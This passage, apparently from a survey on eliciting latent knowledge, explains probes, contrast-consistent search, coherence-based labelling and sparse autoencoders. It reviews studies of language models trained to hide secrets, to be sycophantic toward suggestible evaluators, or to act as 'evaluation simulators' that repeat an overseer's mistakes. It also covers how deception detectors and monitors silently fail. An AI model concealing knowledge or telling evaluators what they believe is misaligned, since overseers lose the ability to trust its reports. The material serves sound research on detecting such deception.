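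A linear probe can't imitate human reasoning with a weighted sum, but it can still report what a person would believe if the network has already worked that out. Predicting what people write often requires predicting what they believe, so a language model may represent both the truth and the common opinion. For example, an activation might consist of two numbers, where the first is 1 if the diamond is there and −1 if it is gone, and the second is 1 if a person would think it is there and −1 otherwise. The three rows of the table then correspond to the activations (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1).

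A direct translator would use the weights (1, 0), and a human simulator would use (0, 1). If the 30 wrong labels are included, the maximum-margin method described earlier chooses the simulator's weights. If they are left out, it gives both numbers equal weight, and the probe's score for a convincing copy is −1 + 1 = 0, which favors neither answer. Leaving out the wrong labels therefore keeps the probe from becoming a human simulator but isn't enough to make it a direct translator.

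### What the impossibility theorem proves

Friedl and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem about training by feedback. They use causal influence diagrams, which have a node for each variable in the environment, one for each decision, and one for the utility, the score that training maximises. Arrows show what influences what, and an arrow from a variable to a decision means that whoever makes the decision can see the variable.

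In the main example, an AI system receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, then a question about the weather, and gives an answer D. The amount of sunshine, Y, affects the measurements, but the developers have no record of it, so nobody can score an answer about sunshine against the true amount. The diagram therefore has no arrow from Y to the utility. Instead, an evaluator makes a best guess, E, from the available information and rewards answers that match it.

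The paper distinguishes truthful answers, which are correct, from honest ones, which give the value to which the system assigns the highest probability. A football referee who believes a linesman's mistaken offside call and passes it on is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that truthful and honest answers are the same for a sufficiently capable system whose observations determine the answer. If the evaluator always knew the truth, rewarding such a system for true answers would therefore reward honesty.

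Now compare two possible goals, where y* is the most probable value of Y given what the system observes:

U = 1 if D = y*, and 0 otherwise

Ũ = 1 if D = E, and 0 otherwise

A system that pursues U is honest, while one that pursues Ũ is an evaluation simulator, a generalisation of the human simulator to any evaluator. According to the theorem, a training method may produce the evaluation simulator if it does not favour any one of the systems that perform perfectly in training, and if the evaluator makes no mistakes under training conditions but some under others.

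The proof uses a system that pursues Ũ under all conditions. The evaluator is always right in training, so E equals y* there and both goals reward the same answers. The system therefore gets a perfect training score by either standard, and a method that uses only scores has no basis for rejecting it. When conditions change and the evaluator errs, the system gives the evaluator's wrong answer.

Suppose, for example, that the evaluator assumes the sun shone on every dry day, which was true throughout training. Then a dry day comes with thick cloud, and the temperature is low enough for a capable system to infer that there was no sun. The honest system answers "no sun" and the simulator answers "sun", although both would have given the same answer to every question in training.

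A companion theorem shows that if the evaluator makes labeling mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every system that performs perfectly in training is dishonest, because a perfect score requires repeating those mistakes.

The paper's title overstates its main theorem, which shows that honesty isn't guaranteed but doesn't establish how likely it is. The result depends heavily on the assumption that training is indifferent between solutions. Real training reaches some solutions more easily than others, and if it reaches honest ones more easily, easy-to-hard generalisation could work well in practice. The paper gives no evidence on whether it does. It also assumes that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables and that each question clearly refers to one of them, so it doesn't address the problem of translating between ontologies.

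The theorem covers only training that depends on the system's behaviour. Methods that read activations use further information, so the theorem neither rules them out nor shows that they work. But a probe that researchers select only for agreeing with an evaluator's labels faces the same tie. To break it, a method has to use some property of the activations that the labels don't supply. Methods that search for consistent answers try to do this. Friedl and colleagues list feedback from interpretability methods as future work.

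Developers can also tell a model how its evaluator goes wrong. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. They deliberately used a flawed reward: rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was. The prompt stated the evaluator's suggestibility. In the test, the prompt described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, a level the model had never seen in training. The model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a version trained without the descriptions.

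The average combines two outcomes. The model learned to use the description in six of the nine training runs and remained sycophantic in the other three. The result is compatible with the theorem, which rules out only certainty. It also depended on the developers knowing and describing the evaluator's weakness, which they can't do for mistakes nobody has noticed.

### Planting knowledge in a model

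Reliable labels can also come from someone who arranged the situation. Christiano and colleagues consider having a person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label the result. Suppose the camera has 100 software weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer would then contradict the operator's correct label.

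This rules out one bad reporter but not a more thorough one that imitates a tireless person checking all 100 weaknesses. That reporter would match every label the operator could supply but would still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

Researchers have applied the same idea to language models by training them to know one thing and say another. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight openly available models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of true-or-false questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained Bob. In arithmetic, for example, Bob's answers treat a result as correct only if its first digit is one too high, so 23 + 45 = 78 counts as true and 23 + 45 = 68 as false.

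Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes only on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer is also the one the model is about to give, so the probes could have learned to predict either. On Bob's prompts, the two answers differ. Probes in the middle layers mostly still predicted the correct answer when the model gave the wrong one, while probes in later layers sometimes predicted the model's answer instead.

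To measure this, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful behaviour a probe recovers:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between the two. In a harder test, the researchers trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The same method recovered 75% of the gap, with an average AUROC of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

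This was encouraging early evidence for easy-to-hard generalisation, but the conditions were favourable. Slightly more than half of random directions also carried over from Alice to Bob, so directions that tracked the truth were not hard to find. The fine-tuning changed the models' weights only slightly and may have left an existing representation of the correct answer in place. A model rewarded for false answers throughout its training might not have one. On the capitals and authors datasets, the models hardly learned Bob's errors, which left almost no gap to recover. The probes had to distinguish the truth from the model's output, not from the labellers' beliefs. All the labels were correct, so the experiment didn't recreate the 30 misleading videos.

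Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, later trained three kinds of model to conceal what they knew. The first gives hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The second follows an encoded instruction in its prompt but refuses to reveal what the instruction says. The third gives advice suited to a user of one gender but denies knowing the user's gender. The researchers checked that each model had learned its secret, for instance by asking the third model questions whose right answer depended on the user's gender. Another language model, acting as an auditor, then used various methods to try to guess the secrets.

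Methods that read activations improved the auditor's guesses, but methods that used only text improved them more. One of the best began the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let the model continue. If a few words can elicit the secret, the experiment is a weak test of whether activations reveal information missing from a model's answers.

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also make the activations unrealistically easy to read. Cywiński and colleagues used only 300 conversations to teach the secret word and 500 examples to teach the user's gender. They mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat to avoid leaving artificial traces. In related work, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) found that the secret word "smile" became a likely prediction from about layer 30 to layer 37 of a model that never wrote it.

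In all these experiments, the researchers knew the answer and had a name for the variable. The auditor also had more information than a real one would, namely that the answer was a single word, an instruction, or a choice between male and female. Researchers must choose a variable before they can plant it, so planted knowledge can't show whether a decoder would find one that nobody has thought of. It also can't show that a model stores what it learned throughout training in the same way as a fact added at the end. Failures are easier to interpret, because if a decoder misses a planted word in a model known to use that word, researchers have little reason to trust it on anything harder.

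### Labelling what a model believes

The quirky experiments also assume that a model which accepts 78 for Bob still believes the answer is 68. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, question assumptions of this kind in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They were looking for examples on which to test detectors of strategic deception, and argue that researchers don't yet have the ones they need.

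A model trained to answer wrongly when it sees a certain name may know that its answer is false. But it may instead have learned that the name changes which answer is right, in which case its answer is honest, or it may be following a reflex that involves no belief about the listener, like an opossum playing dead. Smith and colleagues suggest varying the circumstances to find out which explanation is right. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden may be trying to mislead its owner. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, it has more likely just learned that whining opens the door. Researchers can similarly vary a model's prompt, though each behaviour needs its own investigation.

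Role-play makes it even harder to label deception correctly. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret service agent at a facility under the White House where a security incident has taken place. The President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, which MASK counts as dishonest. But the reply also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as a short story would. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was likely to have written such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher. A decoder that found no intention to deceive might therefore have read the activations correctly, yet been scored as wrong because it disagreed with MASK's label.

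A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, then asked about its identity. A researcher who knows it is Gemini would label the answer "I am Qwen" a lie. But while a request to stop role-playing almost always made Gemini drop the characters from MASK, it was very hard to talk out of claiming to be Qwen. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same effect as telling it that it was Qwen. Smith and colleagues conclude that the original prompt probably changed the model's belief about itself. If so, a decoder that reads "Qwen" from the activations is accurate about what Gemini believes, even though the belief is false.

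These difficulties remain if researchers look only for known falsehoods, where a model believes one thing and states the opposite, rather than for deception in general, because they still have to establish what the model believes. Asking the model again in different words usually helps, but not if it is keeping up a lie. Its written reasoning can show that it is lying when it openly states a plan to deceive. But if researchers label responses from written reasoning, they count every unwritten deception as honest, so they can't use those labels to test whether a detector would catch one. Fine-tuning a model to deceive doesn't help either, because researchers then have to work out what the fine-tuned model believes.

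Knowing the true state of the world is therefore not enough to test whether a decoder reads a model correctly. Suppose the decoder reports that the diamond is gone when it is in fact there. The decoder may have misread the model, or it may have correctly read a model that is mistaken. Only the second is a successful reading, and the tester can't tell which happened from the diamond's position alone.

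Christiano and colleagues offer informal signs that a model knows something, without claiming to define knowledge. The model's computation should contain a feature that reliably tracks the variable, and the model should make better predictions because of it. In the vault, researchers could stage tampering, look for a feature that tracks it, and delete that feature to see whether the predicted videos get worse. But they can check the feature only against tampering they already know about, and have to assume that it also tracks tampering they don't know about.

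## Searching for a model's knowledge without labels

When people can't label what a model knows, they may still be able to recognise its knowledge by its logical consistency. Anyone who believes that cats are mammals must reject the claim that they are not, and the same goes for beliefs that nobody else can check. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses this property to search activations for a direction that separates true claims from false ones. CCS needs no labels, but researchers still have to write the questions, so it could help with variables that people can't measure only if they can name them.

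### How contrast-consistent search works

For each yes-or-no question, the researcher records the activations for a contrast pair. The two activations differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and also because one completed claim is true and the other false. To remove the effect of the final word, the researcher normalises the activations by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation.

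Suppose each activation has two numbers. The first is 5 after "Yes" and −5 after "No", and the second is 1 if the answer is correct and −1 if it is wrong. "Are cats mammals?" then gives (5, 1) for "Yes" and (−5, −1) for "No", while "Is 22 + 59 = 237?" gives (5, −1) for "Yes" and (−5, 1) for "No". The average across the two questions is (5, 0) for "Yes" and (−5, 0) for "No". Subtracting each answer's average from its activations leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1) for the cats question and (0, −1) and (0, 1) for the arithmetic question, so only the number that marks whether the answer is correct still varies.

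A linear probe then turns each normalised activation into a number between 0 and 1. Write p⁺ for its output on the "Yes" completion and p⁻ for its output on the "No" completion. An optimiser adjusts the probe to minimise the average, over all questions, of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term measures consistency. It is zero when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its negation should. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 every time, so the second term measures confidence and is small only if at least one output is close to 0. Three pairs of outputs show how the terms work together:

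| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

For a new question, the probe's answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.9 for the pair (0.9, 0.1).

The reversed pair (0.1, 0.9) has the same loss of 0.01, so training doesn't determine whether a high output means "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, which requires labels. They suggested using claims joined by "and" instead. If a probe gives A and B opposite answers, one of them must be false, so "A and B" is false too. The probe's output for "A and B" then shows whether high or low means "false". Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used similar logic in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* to make CCS fully unsupervised.

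Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, using questions such as whether a film review is positive. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers (after a correction for favouring one answer) and 83.7% for a supervised probe. These averages exclude one model that had been trained on most of the datasets. When the researchers began the prompt for another model, UnifiedQA, with a series of wrong answers, the accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

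This result may not show that a model's knowledge survives when it gives false answers. A series of correct answers affected the models in much the same way, so the unusual prompt may have confused UnifiedQA. Burns and colleagues also pointed out that CCS can work only if the model actively evaluates whether a claim is true, and that nobody knows exactly when models do so.

### Why consistent answers need not be true

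The loss compares the two completions of each question, but not different questions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, used this to prove that, for any two-valued feature of a question, some probe outputs the value of that feature and has zero loss.

Let h be 1 if a question mentions an animal and 0 otherwise, and take the probe that outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The proof has four steps:

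1. The consistency term is (h − (1 − (1 − h)))², which is (h − h)², or 0.
2. Since h is either 0 or 1, one of h and 1 − h is always 0. The smaller output is therefore 0, and so is the confidence term.
3. Both terms are squares and can't be negative, so no probe has a lower loss.
4. The probe's answer is the average of h and 1 − (1 − h), which is h.

This probe answers "yes" to both "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats reptiles?", and "no" to "Is 2 + 2 = 4?". It would get the same loss if h recorded anything else about the question. A real probe's outputs never quite reach 0 or 1, but they can get arbitrarily close. Farquhar and colleagues prove a second theorem that applies to any trained probe and uses a version of the loss that treats outputs near 0 and near 1 alike. Replacing each output p with 1 − p, for any selection of questions, leaves this loss unchanged, so a probe can be turned into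 one that gives any set of answers.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a linear probe can express them. A linear probe needs a direction that encodes whether the completion matches h, with high values for "Yes" when h is 1 and for "No" when h is 0. A direction that encodes only whether the question mentions an animal would fail, because its value is the same for both completions and the outputs would not add up to 1. Whether the completion matches h is a product of two other variables, like the colour of a disc in Othello, and a network may or may not represent it. Only experiments can show whether real activations contain such directions and whether CCS picks them.

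### Inserted words and a character's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and formed contrast pairs from "positive" and "negative". They added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt. They used CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods. The first, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most. The second, k-means, sorts those differences into two clusters.

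Without the extra words, all three methods classified the reviews well. With the words, their accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance. PCA and k-means sorted the prompts by the inserted word instead. Of the CCS probes trained from 50 random starting points, a substantial number identified the word with 100% accuracy. A supervised probe could still read the sentiment of the reviews from the activations, so the activations still contained it.

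Another version of the experiment replaced the random words with a stated opinion, which is more likely to appear in the texts that models read. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and then gave her opinion of the review. The researchers had chosen this opinion at random. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The effect was weaker in T5-FLAN-XXL, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, and was clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

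Farquhar and colleagues also tried a version in which Alice gave no opinion on the final question. The task was to name the topic of a text, and earlier examples in the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers whenever the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given. The probes differed only in their random starting values. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right topic.

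The consistency requirement may also contribute little to CCS's success. In the original tests, Burns and colleagues found that PCA, which does not use consistency, reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agreed more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would. Both seem to pick whatever distinguishes the pairs most strongly, which researchers call the most salient feature. In ordinary datasets, that feature often matches the right answer, so the methods appear to have found knowledge.

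### Whose beliefs does a direction track?

CCS might have found a representation of Alice's beliefs in these experiments, but Farquhar and colleagues caution that there is a simpler explanation. When the prompt states that Alice thinks a review is positive and the completion also ends in "positive", the same word occurs twice. A direction that records whether the two words match would give the same results without representing anyone's beliefs. This explanation fits the experiment on company topics less easily, since Alice had not yet answered the final question.

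Language models probably represent other people's beliefs, because those beliefs help predict what people write. A model may even track separate groups with different politics, cultures and superstitions. A coherent believer rejects the negation of whatever they accept, so the direction for an astrologer's beliefs passes the CCS test just as well as the direction for the model's own. Adding stricter rules of logic would not distinguish the two directions if the astrologer obeys those rules too. For example, the rule for "and" can be used to tell which claims a believer rejects, but not whose beliefs they are.

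Burns has argued that a model contains only a few directions resembling truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the one that represents the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Its length may matter less than whether researchers can tell the entries apart. Testing them on questions that people can answer correctly would rule out the astrologer, but not a human simulator, because it gives the same answers to those questions as a direct translator.

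In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann found that CCS sometimes learns features that are uncorrelated with truth. They also argue that consistency alone can't guarantee that a probe has identified truth. This is a serious problem for a lie detector, which has to compare what a model says with what it believes. If the detector's probe follows popular opinion, it will flag a model as lying when it truthfully contradicts a popular myth, and miss the lie when a model knowingly repeats one.

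### Labels that predict one another

A stricter test of coherence examines the answers to many questions together. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). ICM uses a model's predictions instead of its activations, but it also aims to get answers out of a model without labelled data. It gives every example in a dataset a label, such as "true" or "false", and searches for the set of labels that is most coherent according to the model's predictions.

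The main part of the score is mutual predictability, which measures how well the model can guess each label after reading all the others:

P(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples)

Here xᵢ is an example, such as a proposed solution to a mathematics problem, and yᵢ is its label. If the model gives each of four labels a probability of 0.9 given the other three, the sum is 4 × log 0.9, or −0.42. If each probability is only 0.5, the sum is −2.77. The sum is higher when the labels follow a single rule that the model can recognise.

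A set that labels everything "true" would also be easy to predict. ICM therefore subtracts a penalty I(D) for contradictions, such as accepting two different answers to the same problem:

U(D) = α P(D) − I(D)

Wen and colleagues usually began with α = 50. At that value, the scores of the two sets of labels in the example differ by more than 100 points, while a contradiction lowers the score by only one or two. The penalty is too weak to prevent contradictions, so the search also repairs them directly.

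Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the search builds one up gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model considers most likely in light of the existing labels. The search may pick an example that already has a label, which lets it correct early mistakes.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, compare the consistent ways to label the pair and keep the one with the highest score.
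4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, keep the change with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on.

Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a poor start. With the paper's settings, the search accepts a 5-point drop 61% of the time at the first step and about 2% of the time at the thousandth. It needs two to four steps per label on average. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels or show it the labelled examples in a prompt.

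Wen and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on ICM's labels with models fine-tuned on reference labels on three datasets. The task in GSM8K is to judge whether a solution to a school mathematics problem is correct. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and the task in Alpaca is to judge which of two responses is more helpful and harmless.

| Task | Trained on reference labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
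| GSM8K | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | not reported |

The reference labels are correct answers, except for Alpaca, where each is one person's judgement. The comparison with CCS somewhat favours ICM, because fine-tuning can change the whole model, while a CCS probe reads a single layer.

In the author-gender task, the model read two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to pick the one by the man. The researchers recruited five people to try the task, and they got only 60% of the test pairs right. ICM therefore elicited an ability that people lacked and could not have taught through their labels. The researchers could still check the model's answers because the bloggers had stated their own gender. This is the best evidence so far that coherence can replace labels where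 a model exceeds its overseers, but it covers a concept that the model already had and that the prompt named.

To show where ICM fails, Wen and colleagues made pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun", counted that one as better, and asked a model to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. Failure was inevitable because nobody could have inferred this preference from the prompt. The result still shows that ICM finds the concept the model associates with the question, which may differ from the concept the researcher had in mind.

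Another of their tests suggests that ICM's mistakes are systematic. The researchers randomly changed some correct labels until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's labels. Models trained on ICM's labels did better, probably because those labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. That fit would also make ICM's errors harder to notice than random ones, since the errors would follow a pattern consistent with that understanding.

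### Three conditions that break the methods

The benchmarks so far suit these methods because they contain few features more salient than truth, about as many true claims as false ones, and questions with definite answers. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets that lack each of these advantages. They tested CCS, PCA, several prompting methods, and an easy-to-hard probe on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They trained the probe on labelled claims about which of two numbers is larger.

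They used bootstrapped prompting instead of ICM. In this method, which needs less compute, a model repeatedly relabels examples after reading its own earlier labels. Previous work had found the resulting labels about as accurate as ICM's.

**Salient features other than truth.** In one test, each GSM8K problem came with a correct and an incorrect solution, and the prompt said that a professor agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to one of the solutions changed most scores by less than 5 points, and changing the grammatical tense changed them by less than 2. Evidently, the more salient a feature is to the model, the more it lowers accuracy.

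The researchers also used datasets without inserting anything into them. LIAR contains political claims labeled for factual correctness and political leaning, which are uncorrelated. Every method followed political leaning, as it should, when the prompt was about which claims were left-wing. When the prompt was about which claims were factually correct, all but one group of methods still followed political leaning more closely than correctness.

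Civil Comments contains readers' comments on news sites. The researchers asked whether each comment was sexually explicit, but nearly all the methods tracked toxicity about as closely as sexual explicitness, or more closely. Only bootstrapped prompting avoided this, and it was among the methods that had failed on LIAR.

**Imbalanced data.** Normalisation assumes balanced answers, but an overseer looking for rare misconduct will have thousands of harmless examples and perhaps no harmful ones. In the earlier example with two numbers, the second number recorded whether the completed claim was true. If the right answer is "yes" to nine questions out of ten, that number averages 0.8 over the "Yes" completions, and subtracting the average leaves only 0.2 for the true ones. If the answer is always "yes", the average is 1, and normalisation removes all the information about truth.

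The results only partly fit this reasoning. When Canavan and colleagues trained CCS and PCA on GSM8K data with only correct solutions, both methods did much worse than with balanced data. With only incorrect solutions, they did as well as with balanced data or better, although normalisation should have removed just as much as it did with only correct solutions. The researchers call this surprising and do not explain it.

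A more realistic test used sequences of ten computer commands. In the malicious ones, an AI system downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware while supposedly doing another task. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, no unsupervised method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe avoided the imbalanced data because it learned only from claims about numbers. It reached 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one. In an online summary, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues note that unsupervised methods did poorly even on balanced data, partly because features such as answer length were more salient than safety.

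Some questions have no factual answer, or none that the model can infer. The CCS loss encourages overconfidence on these questions because it is lower for extreme outputs, even if the model is uncertain. For example, a probe that outputs 0.6 and 0.4 for a pair has a loss of 0.16, while one that outputs 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.0001.

Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as views on gun rights. They measured the share of variance in a method's scores that came from differences among the mathematics solutions. If correct solutions score 4 and incorrect ones −4, their variance is 16. If half the opinions score 1 and half −1, their variance is 1, so mathematics accounts for 16/17, or 94%, which is close to the ideal of 100%. If the opinions also score 4 and −4, the share is 50%.

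Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method stayed below 60%, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. CCS separated mathematics from politics instead of correct from incorrect. Bootstrapped prompting ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct. A reader who saw only the scores would have mistaken these results for the model's knowledge.

### Two partial remedies

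Even if the most salient direction is wrong, another may be right, so Canavan and colleagues combined the scores of 128 or 256 probes, using either random directions or the leading directions from PCA. One version, called ensembling by consensus, adds the probes one at a time and reverses any probe that disagrees with the others on more than half of the examples. This can help if the probes make different mistakes, but not if most track the same political leaning.

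The other remedy adds labelled data from an easy task. The simplest version trains one probe to minimise the CCS loss on the hard questions and the ordinary supervised loss on the easy ones. A more elaborate version weights each probe in an ensemble by its performance on the easy questions, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of a probe at chance. The unlabelled questions are meant to supply candidates that matter for the hard task, and the labelled ones to rule out candidates unrelated to truth.

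Ensembles of PCA directions were the only group of methods that tracked factual correctness on LIAR when the prompt specified it. They failed on Civil Comments, as did most other methods. The remedies sometimes did better than the existing methods, but no method was reliable across all three conditions.

An earlier repair, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), changes the normalisation. The paper observes that subtracting the averages removes only the most salient difference, and that the next most salient one may not be knowledge. Its method sorts the contrast pairs into clusters and normalises each cluster separately. If the clusters match the inserted words "Banana" and "Shed", this removes the average difference between pairs with one word and pairs with the other. Canavan and colleagues found that the method did not appreciably improve accuracy on the problems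 with a professor's opinion.

These tests have limits. Few real tasks mix school mathematics with political opinions, and some methods may have failed only because the two kinds of text look so different. The researchers left out methods that fine-tune the model, so the tests don't show how well the full version of ICM would do. They also did not study models that deliberately interfere with attempts to read them.

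### Why failures would be silent

Researchers discovered all these failures by comparing a method's output with the right answers. They would not have those answers in the cases the methods were designed for. Suppose a company uses an unsupervised probe to look for AI agents that break the law in ways people would not notice. The probe scores 10,000 records of agents' work, and staff read the 100 it rates most suspicious and find nothing illegal. The agents may have behaved well, the probe may have selected the longest records, or the 100 records may contain crimes that the staff failed to recognise.

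Researchers could not use the method's own measurements to decide whether it had found the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe that tracks an irrelevant feature can have as low a loss as one that tracks truth. A second unsupervised method may agree with the first because both track the same salient feature. Good results on GSM8K would show only that the method works when truth stands out, the answers are balanced and every question has an answer. Canavan and colleagues warn that researchers might therefore not notice that a method is inadequate until it fails catastrophically.

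Researchers can still run some checks without knowing the right answers. Farquhar and colleagues recommend changing the prompts in ways that should not matter. For example, the company could add a professor's opinion to half of its records and see whether the probe's scores follow that opinion. If the scores do, the probe is unreliable. Otherwise, the company has ruled out one irrelevant feature, and it can test only for features that somebody has thought of.

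## Finding variables that nobody has named

Contrast-consistent search and related methods can't reveal a state variable that nobody has thought to ask about. To find such a variable, researchers need a method that derives candidate variables from the activations.

An early attempt went halfway. Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, gave a probe a coarse yes-or-no label and let it divide the "yes" cases into finer categories of its own. In one task, the probe had to say whether a phrase named an entity, such as a person, a place or a date, but its training labels did not record which kind. The method, latent subclass learning, gives the probe N hidden classes (32 in the paper), each with its own row of weights Wᵢ. For an activation h, the probe computes

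P(yes | h) = σ(log Σᵢ exp(Wᵢh))

where σ turns a score into a probability. Suppose there are two classes and they score 2 and −1. The exponentials are 7.39 and 0.37, which add up to 7.76, and the probability of "yes" is 7.76/(1 + 7.76), or 89%. One high score is enough for a "yes", so each class can specialise in a different kind of entity. The class with the highest score becomes the phrase's category. Two further terms in the loss reward the probe for using many classes overall and for putting each phrase clearly into one of them. On the language model BERT, the probe effectively used about three classes without these terms and seven with them.

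Some of the resulting categories matched those of human annotators. The classes for ELMo, another language model, separated people from other entities. BERT's classes grouped people with countries and nationalities but separated out dates. In both models, the classes grouped numbers up to about seven with ordinals such as "third" and separated them from larger numbers, which did not match the annotators' categories. But the researchers still chose the coarse label, so the method can discover kinds of entity but not variables unrelated to entities.

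### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels at all. It is a small second network that researchers train to copy the activations of the first. It has many more features than the activation has numbers, but it may use only a few of them at a time. An encoder computes the strength of each feature, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

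ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction that the feature adds to the copy ĥ. In the standard version that Barez and colleagues describe in their survey, the optimiser minimises the average, over a large collection of activations, of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises inaccurate copies, the second penalises strong features, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers usually fix the length of every decoder column at 1. Otherwise the optimiser could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns to compensate, without making the features sparser.

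Researchers expect this to reveal variables because they suspect that networks store more variables than they have numbers, each as a direction, with few active at any moment. Suppose a layer of the vacuum cleaner's network has two numbers but tracks three rare conditions. An open door adds (5, 0) to the activation, a person in the room adds (0, 5), and a rug under the wheels adds (3, 4). The following autoencoder, with b_dec set to zero, copies all three perfectly:

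| Feature | Strength before ReLU | Decoder direction | Strength for (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h₁ − (3/4)h₂ | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | h₂ − (4/3)h₁ | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 3 | 2.5h₁ + 2.5h₂ − 12.5 | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 |

For the rug, only feature 3 is active, and the copy is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). An autoencoder with only the first two features could also copy (3, 4), using strengths of 3 and 4. But with λ at 0.1, its penalty would be 0.7 instead of 0.5, so training favours a separate feature for the rug, even if nobody has mentioned rugs.

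The penalty also makes the strengths slightly too small. Lowering feature 3 from 5 to 4.95 adds 0.0025 to the copying error but lowers the penalty by 0.005. Top-k autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k strongest features.

The same arithmetic can produce a feature that corresponds to no variable in the network. Suppose the network does not track rugs, and (3, 4) is the sum of a half-open door, which adds (3, 0), and a distant person, which adds (0, 4). If the door and the person always occur together, the loss is still lower with a single feature for the combination. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general rule that, without additional assumptions, no unsupervised method of this kind can reliably separate two features that always occur together.

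Sparsity can also make a feature miss cases it should cover. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a feature for words that start with S fails to activate on "short" because a more specific feature for that word includes part of the general feature's direction. A researcher who relied on the general feature would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the word's first letter.

### Why the data do not determine the variables

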